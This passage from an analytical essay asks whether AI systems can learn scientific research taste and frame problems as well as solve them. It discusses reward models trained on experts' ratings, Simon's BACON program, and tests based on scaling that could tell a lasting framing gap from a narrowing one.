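Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas. *Debate as Reward* (2026) has a similar weakness, because it rewards an idea generator through a debate among AI agents and again relies on an LLM to score the results. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, a person also chose the starting paper, so the generator learned to extend popular work rather than invent a framework.

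### Ratings from working scientists

Bao and colleagues invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints to rate AI-generated hypotheses about their own papers, and 6,749 of them returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Each scientist rated up to five hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them.

The team then trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model, a model that scores outputs as a person would, to predict which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated higher. A random guess would be right half the time. These are the accuracies for two versions, next to the best ready-made reward model and an OpenAI research agent from 2025:

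| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

Bao and colleagues report a gain of up to 27% over the "state of the art", or about 14 percentage points on average. This shows that training on expert ratings helps, but the comparison leaves out the frontier models of 2026, so it doesn't show that a frontier model would need such training.

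They also compare the reward model with human reviewers, who agreed 61% of the time about which of two conference submissions was better. The trained models score one to eight points higher, but they predict how a scientist ranked hypotheses about their own paper, whereas the 61% comes from reviews of finished papers. The 61% figure also mixes the opinions of many people, since the first reviewer of one paper is usually not the first reviewer of the next. For a fair comparison, two scientists would have to rate the same hypotheses. Until then, we can say that the model has learned something about expert opinion, but not that it judges as well as an expert.

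None of the three ratings it learned asks whether the puzzle was worth solving in the first place. The authors had already settled that.

### How an accurate judge can bury a good idea

Citations and ratings reflect the opinions of contemporaries, who tend to prefer familiar ideas. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them. Perceived probability influenced adoption more than twice as much as novelty did. This preference makes sense for scientists who want to avoid wasting a year, but it puts new frameworks at a disadvantage.

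Take the light quanta that Planck excused as a lapse in 1913. Suppose an idea generator of that year based one proposal in ten on light quanta and the rest on the wave theory. Suppose also that a judge trained on the opinions of the day preferred the wave proposal in 80% of mixed pairs, and had no preference between two proposals of the same kind. Against a random opponent, the win rates would be

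$$\text{light quanta: } 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.23$$

$$\text{waves: } 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.53$$

Now let each round of training change the share of each kind in proportion to its win rate. After one round the share of light quanta is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.23}{0.1 \times 0.23 + 0.9 \times 0.53} = 0.046$$

The right idea appeared in 10% of the generator's proposals at the start, 2.0% after two rounds, and 0.8% after three. The judge made no mistake by its own standard, since most physicists of the time did prefer the wave theory. A more accurate judge of their opinions would have removed the idea faster.

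Real training is less crude. Tong and colleagues, for example, add a small penalty for moving away from the original model, but a reward based on win rates still pushes in this direction. That pressure also removes many bad ideas, because most unpopular frameworks are unpopular for good reason. A single laboratory might accept the trade, but if every laboratory used the same judge, the whole field could lose the idea.

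Other proxies have the same problem. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses the venue that accepted a paper instead of its citations, which avoids a long wait. But editors and referees are contemporaries too. Benchmarks can also rely on these proxies. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) scores papers on seven dimensions, with weights derived from how well they predict citation and journal impact in 998 quantum-physics papers, and applies those weights to every discipline. A judge trained on citations could do well on such a benchmark without having better taste. Measuring the taste of human researchers has long posed the same difficulty. *A Measure of Research Taste* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) proposes a replacement for citation metrics that reward sheer output, but the replacement also relies on citations.

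Waiting longer before counting would help with ideas that eventually succeed. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to use later evidence. A "teacher" model is given what happened after a proposal, including results and citations, and revises the written rules that a "student" model uses to judge proposals. The student is given only what was available at the time. It matched the reference verdict on 67% of pairs when the teacher had hindsight, and on 53% when the teacher revised the rules without it. The reference verdicts came from a panel of LLMs that had also been given the later evidence, so the experiment shows that hindsight can improve a judge's rules but not that the verdicts were right. The method also cannot recover the results of work that nobody did.

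Another remedy is to use more than one judge. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each researcher, which could preserve minority tastes. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes prompting an AI agent to adopt a distinct research taste and keep it after a failed experiment. The prompt's example is Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on deep learning for years before it was widely recognised. Persisting with an idea is no evidence that it is right, but a field is less likely to abandon a correct idea if its researchers persist with different ones.

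The training-signal argument is too strong if it means that taste cannot be learned, since models can learn current taste rather well. It is more convincing as a claim about paradigm invention, where current taste is least reliable. Bao and colleagues make a similar distinction between distilling the taste of today's experts and distilling the practice by which taste evolves, which they consider harder. Developers could retrain a judge model on each year's citations, but it would only follow changes in people's opinions.

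### Who decides what is worth knowing?

Another argument for the structural view would hold even if developers found a perfect training signal. Which questions are worth asking depends partly on what people want to know, and skill at research doesn't settle what they ought to want. Suppose a health agency can pay for either a study of a rare childhood disease or a study of back pain, which affects millions. Even if an AI system could predict the results of both studies and exactly how many people each would help, the agency would still have to decide how much a child's life matters compared with many people's comfort. The people who pay for the research and live with its results have a claim to make that decision.

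Fan and colleagues found a small version of this among seven quantum-algorithm researchers. Their system scored proposals on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and two of the researchers made opposite choices between the same proposals. Overall, though, the group's tastes did not differ greatly. Predictions based on shared taste scored 0.680 on an accuracy measure that gives more weight to confident choices, and adapting them to each researcher raised the score only to 0.693.

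This argument from purposes is about authority more than capability. An accountant may know better than her client which investment will pay, but the money is still the client's. Similarly, an AI system might choose questions better than any scientist and still need permission to pursue them. Testing how good a system's taste is therefore can't refute or strengthen the argument.

It also covers less of framing than the structural view needs. A scientist's purposes can be a reason to study a disease, but whether to regard it as an infection or a fault of the immune system depends on how the disease works. Lavoisier and his rivals all wanted to understand combustion, and his decision to weigh the air was better because of facts about air. Most framing depends on facts in this way. An AI system could do it for goals that people had chosen, and people could also let the system choose some of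 the goals.

Even if people approve every project, they may not keep much control over research, because the questions they can ask depend on the concepts they have. Nobody could want to know the charge of the electron before there was a concept of the electron. If AI systems come to supply most of the new concepts, they will influence what people want to know.

*Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Duraisamy, 2025) combines both kinds of argument. Duraisamy wants human judgement in AI research systems "not as a temporary scaffold but as a permanent architectural component", mainly because experiments give ambiguous feedback. If an attempt to synthesise a compound fails, the instrument may be badly calibrated, the model may be wrong or the compound may be impossible to make, and the right lesson depends on which of these happened.

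But a human chemist faces the same three explanations. She tells them apart by recalibrating the instrument, repeating the synthesis and checking the model's other predictions, and an AI system with access to a laboratory could do the same. The ambiguity means that judgement is needed, but not that a human must supply it. Current systems may well be bad at this kind of judgement, which is a reason to keep people involved for now.

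Duraisamy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems and to the physicist Roger Penrose's claim that human insight goes beyond any algorithm. Gödel proved that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. This may show that a system cannot deduce everything about nature from fixed axioms, but a physicist cannot do so either. Duraisamy's remedy is to do experiments, which machines can also do. Penrose's claim, if true, would rule out a machine substitute for human insight, but it is highly controversial and Duraisamy does not defend it.

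His remaining reason is that people supply the values that direct the search, including during paradigm shifts, when the standards for judging theories change. This repeats the argument from purposes and adds a point about standards, which is partly a question of capability. Because he accepts that his proposed system could in principle run autonomously, his case for a permanent human role is best read as advice on how to build such systems, and developers could choose not to follow it.

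## Why might the gap close as systems improve?

Developers who ignored that advice would be betting that AI systems can learn to frame problems well. The oldest argument that they can comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who held that finding a problem takes the same kind of thinking as solving one.

### Is finding a problem a kind of problem solving?

In a 1973 paper on ill-structured problems, Simon considered an architect who starts designing a house without a full list of requirements or a definite test of success. The architect never has to deal with the whole vague problem at once. He might remember that the house needs heating, work on that as a fairly well-defined problem, and be reminded of other requirements as he does, so the problem gradually acquires a structure. Simon concluded that there is no sharp boundary between vague and well-defined problems, and that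 people don't need a special kind of thinking for the vague ones.

In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) thought that scientists, like chess players, rely on heuristic search, using rules of thumb to explore a space of possibilities too large to check completely. They can search this way for laws and experiments, but also for problems and new ways to represent a phenomenon.

The search for a problem often starts with a surprise. As a student in 1935, Simon studied how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying activity leaders. He had learned in economics that the last dollar spent on each should bring the same return. He found nobody who thought about the budget this way, and he couldn't see how anyone could, because nobody knew how to weigh a tidier playground against a better leader. He began asking how people decide when they can't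 do what economic theory requires, and he was still working on that question 52 years later.

Simon saw nothing mysterious in this. A program would need expectations, a way to detect observations that conflict with them, and rules for following up those conflicts. He and Deepak Kulkarni built such a program, KEKADA, which simulates how the biochemist Hans Krebs discovered the way the body makes urea. But Simon admitted that they had not worked out what KEKADA would still need to reproduce his own discovery in Milwaukee.

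### How BACON found Kepler's third law

BACON, an earlier program by Simon and his colleagues, looks for laws in numerical data. In its simplest form it has three rules:

- If a quantity has the same value in every case, report it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one quantity falls as another rises, calculate their product.

Here are the six planets that Kepler knew, with modern values for their distance $D$ from the sun (the Earth's distance is 1) and their period $P$, the time they take to go round it, in years:

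| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

The program starts with only the columns for $D$ and $P$ and works out the others:

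1. $D$ and $P$ rise together, so it calculates their ratio, $D/P$.
2. $D/P$ falls as $D$ rises, so it calculates their product, $D^2/P$.
3. $D^2/P$ rises as $D/P$ falls, so it calculates their product, $D^3/P^2$.
4. $D^3/P^2$ is the same for every planet, so it reports a law.

In these units the law is $P = D^{3/2}$, Kepler's third law. Kepler had been looking for a relation between distance and period since the 1590s but did not find this one until 1618. The program needs three calculations, which suggests that whoever drew up the table had already done most of the work of finding the law.

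In a 1988 article, reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014), the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi objected that the program BACON finds regularities only in data that its programmers selected because they knew the regularities were there. The programmers also gave it the ability to describe those regularities. He wrote that a reasonably bright high school student with the same help could eventually make the same "discoveries", and that nobody would call the student creative.

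The planetary table shows how much the choice of data can contribute to finding a law. Astronomers saw only a planet's direction in the sky, and Copernicus's sun-centred system let them calculate the planets' relative distances from the sun. A program given the column $D$ therefore starts with a result of the Copernican revolution. Simon partly conceded this when he compared finding a law to cooking rabbit stew, where you must first catch the rabbit, which here is the data. He could recall finding suitable data only once in his own career.

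### Simon's reply and where it runs out

Csikszentmihalyi had argued earlier that formulating problems distinguishes more creative scientists from less creative ones, and that computer models leave out the motivation and curiosity behind it. In a published reply, which Csikszentmihalyi's article quotes, Simon argued that when Krebs took up a new academic post he had to design a research programme, and "that was the problem he had to solve". Krebs could do so with ordinary heuristics, such as using whatever comparative advantage he had, so Simon concluded that finding a problem was "problem solving of a normal kind".

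Csikszentmihalyi answered that every academic who wants tenure has to design a research programme, but few find a creative problem. Thousands of investigators presumably knew the same heuristics as Alexander Fleming, but Fleming took the trouble to inspect his leftover dishes and found penicillin. Many brilliant students enter graduate school after 17 years of practice at solving problems and then cannot find an interesting one for a thesis. Csikszentmihalyi suspected that finding and solving problems are separate skills, though he admitted there was little hard evidence.

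The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* describes how some art students treated the task as a problem to solve, while others spent much of their time working out what the visual problem was. The experiment shows that people approach open tasks differently, but not that finding a problem takes a kind of thinking that a program can't carry out.

Simon's position has a different weakness. If finding a problem is a search, somebody has to say what the program searches through and how it recognises a promising candidate. Simon could do this for some of his own discoveries, but only up to a point. In a typical book, about half of the different words occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth occur three times. The share that occurs $i$ times is therefore

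$$f(i) = \frac{1}{i(i+1)}$$

and he thought a search like BACON's could find this formula. Having found it, he had a new problem, which was to explain it. He pictured a cascade of pools, each of which fills from the pool above as fast as it drains into the one below. One pool holds the words that have occurred once so far, the next holds those that have occurred twice, and so on. Using a word again moves it down a pool. From this picture he worked out that a word's chance of being used next must be proportional to the number of times it has already occurred.

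The picture redescribed a fact about books in new variables, as a problem about flows. Simon said he had "not accounted at all for" this step. He noted that three other people had independently found much the same explanation, so it cannot have depended on one exceptional mind. But they had all learned the mathematics of their time, and we can't learn from the coincidence how to program the step.

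Csikszentmihalyi wrote that BACON might begin to approach creativity when it could develop its own heuristics, map the structure of one domain onto another, and rank problems by interest and importance. A modern LLM can write new search rules as code and propose analogies such as the cascade. Judge models trained on citations can rank research ideas, at least by the standards of the day. This doesn't prove that LLMs do these things well, but they are no longer limited to the columns a programmer supplied. Csikszentmihalyi also expected that programs might in the long run replicate the processes we call creative, so his objection gives little support to the structural view.

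Csikszentmihalyi also argued that a program that replicates an old discovery isn't creative, just as someone who copies a Rembrandt perfectly is not as creative as Rembrandt, whose variations were new when he made them. This argument would apply to any program, however capable. It is fair as a rule for giving credit, but we want to know about ability. A forger has seen the original, whereas a program that found Kepler's law without help from anyone who knew the answer would have shown the ability to find such laws, even though the law was old.

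### Will research taste go the way of jokes?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that AI systems may eventually acquire research taste, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. Earlier systems could not explain why a joke is funny, demonstrate theory of mind (an understanding of what other people believe and want) or solve linguistic riddles, and later ones learned to do all three. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also reports that newer models choose the next step in a research session better than older ones.

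Three past successes sound encouraging. Under Laplace's rule of succession, after $s$ successes in $n$ trials the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{3+1}{3+2} = 0.8$$

But the rule assumes that research taste is typical of the same group and that nobody chose the examples because they were successes. A list of skills that models have gained leaves out those they still lack. Anthropic's broader claim, that every capability it can measure has followed the same upward curve, avoids some of this selection bias, but taste is unusually hard to measure.

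It is more useful to ask how models could have learned the earlier skills. Riddles have answers that a model can learn from. Stories often reveal what a character wrongly believed, so keeping track of beliefs helps a model predict the text. Explanations of jokes have no answer key, but a human rater can usually tell within seconds whether one is right, so developers can reward good ones in preference training. Research questions are harder to reward this way because nobody can tell within seconds whether one will be fruitful.

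This difference supports the training-signal argument but doesn't prove it. Google had trained PaLM only to predict text, yet in 2022 it could explain jokes, so a model can acquire a skill without being rewarded for it specifically. The scientific literature also has plenty about good questions, in review articles, histories and the introductions to papers, though much less about bad ones.

The comparison also slightly favors the models. Explaining a joke is like explaining why an old question turned out to be important, which a model can learn from books, but posing an important new question is more like writing a joke that makes people laugh. So the precedents are better evidence that models will learn to choose between proposals than that they will invent frameworks.

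Anthropic is also cautious, saying it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could produce the judgment needed to choose problems. In one scenario, which it considers unlikely, more computation and data never produce the judgment of a great researcher, and further progress needs a new idea such as a replacement for the transformer. Scale alone would then not close the gap, but people would still not have a permanent role.

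### Can many poor guesses replace one good choice?

A system with poor taste might not need good taste if it can try ideas cheaply. Suppose that an experienced researcher's ideas work one time in five and a model's work one time in a hundred. If the model tries $n$ independent ideas, each with probability $p$ of working, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$ for the model and $p = 0.2$ for the researcher. The model then needs 23 tries to match the researcher's chance of success in one. If each try costs $c$, the average cost of a success is $c/p$. The model is therefore the better choice if trying one of its ideas costs less than a twentieth as much as trying one of the researcher's.

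Some AI research already meets this condition. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. The measure of success was

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

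Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about \$18,000 of computation. They designed every experiment themselves and shared their findings. Their search made up for any lack of taste in choosing experiments, but people had framed the question by choosing the problem and the scoring. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

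The economics change when experiments are expensive. If testing each idea requires a \$50,000 synthesis, the expected cost of finding one that works is \$250,000 for the researcher's ideas and \$5 million for the model's.

A weak test of success causes a different problem. Suppose the test passes every good idea but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 ideas from the model, 100 are good and all of them pass, along with 495 bad ones. Only 17% of the ideas that pass are good, compared with 83% for the researcher. Generating more ideas doesn't change these percentages, so somebody still needs the taste to sort the good ideas from the bad.

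More tries also don't help if the right idea is outside the space being searched, because $p$ is then zero. Suppose a program with only BACON's three rules receives the angles at which light enters and leaves a piece of glass. Under the law of refraction, the ratio of the *sines* of these angles is constant. The program will never find this law by multiplying and dividing the angles, because it has no rule for taking a sine.

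An LLM's space of ideas is far larger, but its guesses are not independent. Bisht and colleagues measured 2.9 distinct ideas in every ten hypotheses. At that rate, a model would need about 80 hypotheses to produce 23 distinct ideas, and probably more, since later hypotheses are likely to repeat earlier ones.

The argument is weakest for paradigm invention, because a framework helps determine what counts as success. Lavoisier's weighing could not settle much for chemists who didn't expect the weights to balance. A system that compared thousands of frameworks would need a test that works for all of them, and would have to develop each one far enough to test it fairly. Before it is developed that far, a promising framework may look worse than the old one, as Einstein's 1913 draft of general relativity did.

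Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, suggests borrowing a technique called simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a step that makes things worse. In the usual version, the probability of accepting a step that raises the cost by $\Delta C$ is

$$e^{-\Delta C/T}$$

The "temperature" $T$ starts high so that the search can leave a mediocre solution, then falls so that the search settles on a good one. The equivalent in science would be to fund some work on frameworks that don't yet outperform the accepted ones. Cheap AI agents could make this more affordable if the work is mostly thinking and calculation.

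### An AI system has no career to protect

Mabrok recommends this because he thinks science is stuck. He gives each possible framework $f$ a cost $C(f)$, which combines what it fails to predict, how hard it is to calculate with, and how much it obscures. Scientists reduce the cost in small steps:

$$f_{t+1} = f_t - \eta\,\nabla C(f_t)$$

where $\eta$ is how quickly the community absorbs changes. The process stops at a local minimum, where no small change helps even though a very different framework might be much better. This is only an analogy, since nobody can measure the cost of a framework, and his case rests on historical examples.

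One example is geometric algebra, a mathematical language that William Clifford developed in 1878. Physicists instead adopted Josiah Willard Gibbs's vector calculus, which was less general but easier to teach. David Hestenes revived Clifford's system in the 1960s and showed that it reduces Maxwell's equations to a single equation, but it remains marginal in physics teaching. Mabrok blames cases like this on habits of thought, the mathematical tools scientists inherit, and institutions. Referees judge new work by the methods they learned, funders want preliminary results, and a physicist who has spent years mastering one method loses a lot by switching.

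Mabrok argues that an AI system learns from the same literature as scientists but doesn't inherit the mechanisms that keep them in their existing approaches. It has no career to protect and no funder to please. A system could also systematically check abandoned methods from the literature against current problems. A thousand old methods and a thousand open problems make a million pairs, far too many for a person but perhaps not for a group of agents. Haithem Taha did something similar by hand when he used a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics to build a new theory of aerodynamic lift. He had spent years studying the history of mechanics without publishing anything from it.

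Mabrok's argument is attractive when the task is to redescribe old problems, but content and mechanism are harder to separate than he suggests. A model trained on physics has seen far more worked examples in vector calculus than in geometric algebra, and will probably make fewer mistakes with it. That makes it harder for the model to switch, much as it is for a physicist. Models can also pick up journals' preferences from the text they are trained on, which may be why the LLMs in Bao and colleagues' test proposed so few null hypotheses. Rewards based on citations or ratings would strengthen the profession's influence.

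Mabrok reports no experiment showing how far models escape these influences. He says that AI has no bias towards linear or visual thinking, but models learn from text written by people who have both biases. He gives the example of AlphaGo, whose strange moves surprised expert Go players. AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner, but a new framework for physics can't be scored this way.

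Freedom from career pressure also doesn't grow with scale, since neither small nor large models have careers. A larger model might make better use of that freedom, because it may understand an obscure method well enough to apply it. But as Mabrok acknowledges, matching old methods to new problems would produce new connections between existing frameworks rather than new frameworks. His more speculative proposal for producing new frameworks is to have AI systems develop physics from a different starting point, such as Leibniz's idea that space is only a set of relations between things, and compare the results.

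He also thinks that AI could make the lock-in worse. Most AI tools for science speed up work within existing frameworks, and the more productive a framework becomes, the more scientists give up by leaving it. This could still affect what an AI system works on, even though the system may have no career, because the people who decide that usually have careers.

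## What evidence about scaling would tell the two views apart?

Both views allow that AI systems currently frame problems worse than they solve them, so finding such a gap supports neither. They disagree about what happens to the gap as systems improve. Let $H_F$ be the human score on a test of framing and $M_F(c)$ the score of a model with general capability $c$, and let $H_E$ and $M_E(c)$ be the scores on a test of execution. The two gaps are

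$$G_F(c) = H_F - M_F(c) \qquad\qquad G_E(c) = H_E - M_E(c)$$

On the structural view, $G_E$ shrinks towards zero as $c$ rises, but $G_F$ stops shrinking while people are still ahead. On the narrowing view, $G_F$ also heads for zero, though perhaps later or more slowly. Here are some invented gaps, in percentage points, for three models of increasing capability:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
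| Execution gap | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Framing gap, structural view | 50 | 44 | 43 |
| Framing gap, narrowing view | 50 | 44 | 33 |

The test that would tell the two views apart is whether framing scores flatten below the human level while execution keeps improving. Models A and B alone are not enough to show this. Slow progress in framing doesn't support the structural view, because the narrowing view also expects framing to lag. Early progress doesn't count against the structural view either, since a system might learn to pose modest questions and then get stuck.

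These predictions leave out the argument from purposes, which no test of ability can settle.

### One measurement can point either way

In economics, the framing gap looks much bigger than the execution gap. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, compared 912 papers that AI systems produced from start to finish, including the choice of question, with 41 human papers from two leading journals. Language models trained on publication decisions scored a summary of each paper's idea, and another model scored the execution of the full paper. The gap in Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li divides 2.23 by the sum of the two and so attributes 71% of the overall gap to ideas.

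This comparison favours the human ideas, though. The idea judges had learned to predict the prestige of the journal that would publish an idea, and all the human papers came from prestigious journals. The AI systems were also set up to look for natural experiments. As a result, 74% of their papers used difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers. This method compares changes in a group affected by a policy with changes in an unaffected group. Li thinks this narrow choice of methods may have caused part of the idea gap. If so, a better pipeline could shrink the gap without a larger model.

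In other tests, LLMs framed problems better than they solved them, or scored higher than people. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Are We?* that LLMs came close to experts at identifying and formulating the problems in a Chinese postgraduate mathematical modelling contest. They did much worse at solving the mathematical models, writing the code and analysing the results. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) asked 35 LLMs and 75 people to connect unrelated things, such as a blue whale and a mattress, and to invent new concepts from the connections. Nearly every model outscored the people. But even the best models struggled to find an abstraction that covered both things, which is probably closer to what a new framework requires.

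A test that works for people may also mean little for machines. In a popular creativity test, the task is to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. People average 78.4 and LLMs 81.1. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) wrote a simple program that picks distant words one after another. It scores 94.1, even though it can't come up with a research question.

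Changes in the gap are easier to interpret than its size, because the human score cancels out:

$$G_F(c_1) - G_F(c_2) = M_F(c_2) - M_F(c_1)$$

The human score is still needed to tell whether a plateau lies below human level.

### Four tests

| Test | If the structural view is right | If the narrowing view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same framing test to models that differ only in compute | Execution scores keep rising, but framing scores flatten below the human score | Both keep rising, even if framing lags |
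| Remove human framing step by step, and repeat with each generation of models | Each generation loses about as much as the last | Each generation loses less |
| Let the model spend more computation on each answer | At best it produces more good questions, but it does not get better at picking them out | Stronger models produce better questions and also pick them out better |
| Count the hours of human direction per accepted result | Hours spent on execution fall, but hours spent on framing level off | Both fall towards zero |

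A result that fits one column counts against the other view, provided execution improved over the same range of models. If execution did not improve either, the models were probably too similar for the test to be informative.

### Models that differ only in compute

For this test, developers would train models of several sizes on the same data using the same method. Each model would then receive the same observations and literature, but no question, and would have to propose one.

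Existing comparisons come close in some respects. Liu and colleagues ran their contest test on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Scores for identifying and formulating problems rose with size and then tapered off, while scores for execution stayed low and fairly flat. The structural view predicts the reverse. But the organisers had written the problems and experts had approved the list of subtasks, so "formulation" meant turning a given problem into mathematics. The largest model tested, with 235 billion parameters, belongs to the later Qwen3 series, so its scores may differ from the others' because of its data or training rather than its size.

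The choice of scoring rubric can also hide a trend. Scores from Liu and colleagues' detailed criteria had an agreement of 0.673 with expert graders, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a generic rubric, the agreement was 0.012, and most reports got between 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10 regardless of their quality. A researcher using the generic rubric might have concluded that scale makes no difference.

Several other results show improvement with model size. In *Mechanisms of Matter* (2025), scores on tasks about scientific hypotheses rise with the logarithm of model size within the Qwen2.5 family. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) reports that accuracy rises from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 mini to the full GPT-5. However, *CreativeBench* (2026), which scores solutions on correctness and novelty, reports that scaling helps models combine known ideas more than it helps them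 explore unfamiliar ones. The paper attributes this to models favouring routine solutions more strongly when they have learned their data better. A defender of the structural view would expect this mechanism, but the benchmark supplies the problems, so it does not test whether models can frame problems themselves.

Weak execution can also make good framing look bad. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model's promising ideas that scored poorly because the agent assigned to carry them out could not do so. Researchers can separate the two abilities by having one model propose ideas and another execute them, and varying each model separately. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) kept the experimenter fixed and changed only the model that generated hypotheses. Accuracy in detecting deceptive reviews was 73.1% with o3 as the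 generator and 60.7% with a small Qwen3 model. This favours the view that the gap narrows with scale, at least for generating hypotheses, although people had chosen the datasets and what to predict, and the generators differed in more than size.

*StrategyBench* (2026) paired four sizes of Qwen3 as strategy writers with three sizes as executors. The largest writer produced the best-written strategies, but the second largest often produced the ones that worked best. If a framing test only has judges read proposals, the judges could therefore mistake better writing for better framing.

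A framing test might measure only general capability. Schapiro and Gladstone's team checked creativity tests for this problem by measuring how well each test predicts creative work after controlling for scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With that control, one well-known test, which asks for a word that links three others, no longer significantly predicted the quality of creative writing.

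Subtracting the effect of general capability is a good way to check a test, but a bad way to choose between the two views. The narrowing view holds that general capability is what improves framing, so subtracting its effect also removes the improvement the view predicts. The same data may count against the narrowing view, because the variety of a model's answers fell as its MMLU-Pro score rose, with correlations of −0.59 and −0.32 on two benchmarks. But the models came from different developers, so something other than scale, such as preference training, may explain the drop.

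### Taking the human framing away

Researchers could turn the formulation levels into an experiment by varying the instructions. They would give the same system three versions of each of a few hundred topics: a precise question (F-0), a broad objective (F-1), and only the name of the field (F-2). Judges who don't know which version the system received would then decide whether each result is worth publishing.

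How researchers measure the loss can affect which view the results seem to support. Suppose an older model produces acceptable results 20% of the time at F-0 and 5% at F-2, while a newer one produces them 80% and 40% of the time. The loss has grown from 15 percentage points to 40, which seems to support the structural view. But the older model kept a quarter of its success without human framing and the newer one kept half, which seems to support the narrowing view. The share kept is the better measure because a model that rarely succeeds can lose only a few points. Researchers should still choose the measure before they see the results.

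The judges must also assess the question, because a system that chooses its own question can choose an easy one. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) points out that correct results are not terribly hard to produce, but interesting and important ones are.

*Scientist World* (2026) includes a partial version of this test. When AI systems started from a published method and tried to improve it, they beat it in 84% of attempts. In a separate "innovate" mode, they beat it in 74%. The difference relates to how much the systems depend on being given a method. In both modes, they were tested on a result that the original researchers had chosen to measure, so people had still chosen the question.

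Published results can't replace the experiment. Tian and Narayanan found only F-0 results, but many of these settle named conjectures, which people had framed before any AI system was involved. For 11 of their 24 entries, the public record is too thin to show even whether researchers prompted the model directly, worked with it interactively or built an automated search around it. To compare generations of models, a researcher would have to control the instructions from the start.

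### More computation per answer

A model that thinks for longer can consider more candidate questions, but it then has to choose one. Researchers can measure how well it generates questions separately from how well it chooses among them by having experts judge all the candidates, including the one it picks.

Suppose each candidate has a 5% chance of being a good question and the model generates 20 independent ones. The chance that at least one is good is

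$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

A model that picks at random will still choose a good question only 5% of the time. If it succeeds 30% of the time, it has captured

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.05}{0.64 - 0.05} = 0.42$$

of the possible gain from selection. The narrowing view predicts that this fraction rises as models improve. If it stays near zero while the 64% rises, the models are becoming more productive without acquiring taste, and people still have to choose. If the 64% does not rise either, generation is also stuck, which is what the structural view would predict for new frameworks.

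An ordinary test of extra computation does not separate these two effects. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* reports diminishing returns from longer reasoning on its research problems, and suggests that discovery calls for other skills, including problem formulation. But the result does not show whether the models had run out of good candidates or failed to recognise them. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) gives a reason to suspect that they failed to recognise them, since methods that use more computation usually rely on easy ways to check intermediate results, and these are scarce in science. If recognition is the problem, a better judge might restore the gains, and developers could look for one without building a larger generator.

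### Hours of human direction

The total hours people spend per accepted result are easy to measure, but a drop in that total is consistent with both views. Suppose a project once took people 10 hours of framing and 30 hours of supervising execution, and now takes 10 hours of framing and 2 of supervision. The total has fallen by 70%, but the time people spend on framing hasn't changed. Researchers therefore need to record what the hours were for.

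Even the number of hours people spend on framing can be misleading. If a person spends 10 hours on a question and the system then produces ten papers about it instead of one, the framing time per paper falls from 10 hours to one, although the system has framed nothing. Hours per accepted question would be a better measure than hours per paper. Time spent approving a project for ethical or financial reasons should be counted separately, because it would remain even if the machine were the better scientist.

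The narrowing view would be hard to defend if the hours people spend framing each question stayed level through several generations of models while supervision fell to almost nothing. The same would be true of the structural view if people spent almost no time on framing and independent experts still judged the questions to be as good as before. The experts' judgment is essential because a laboratory can always save hours by accepting worse questions.

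### Judges, leaks and the missing answer key

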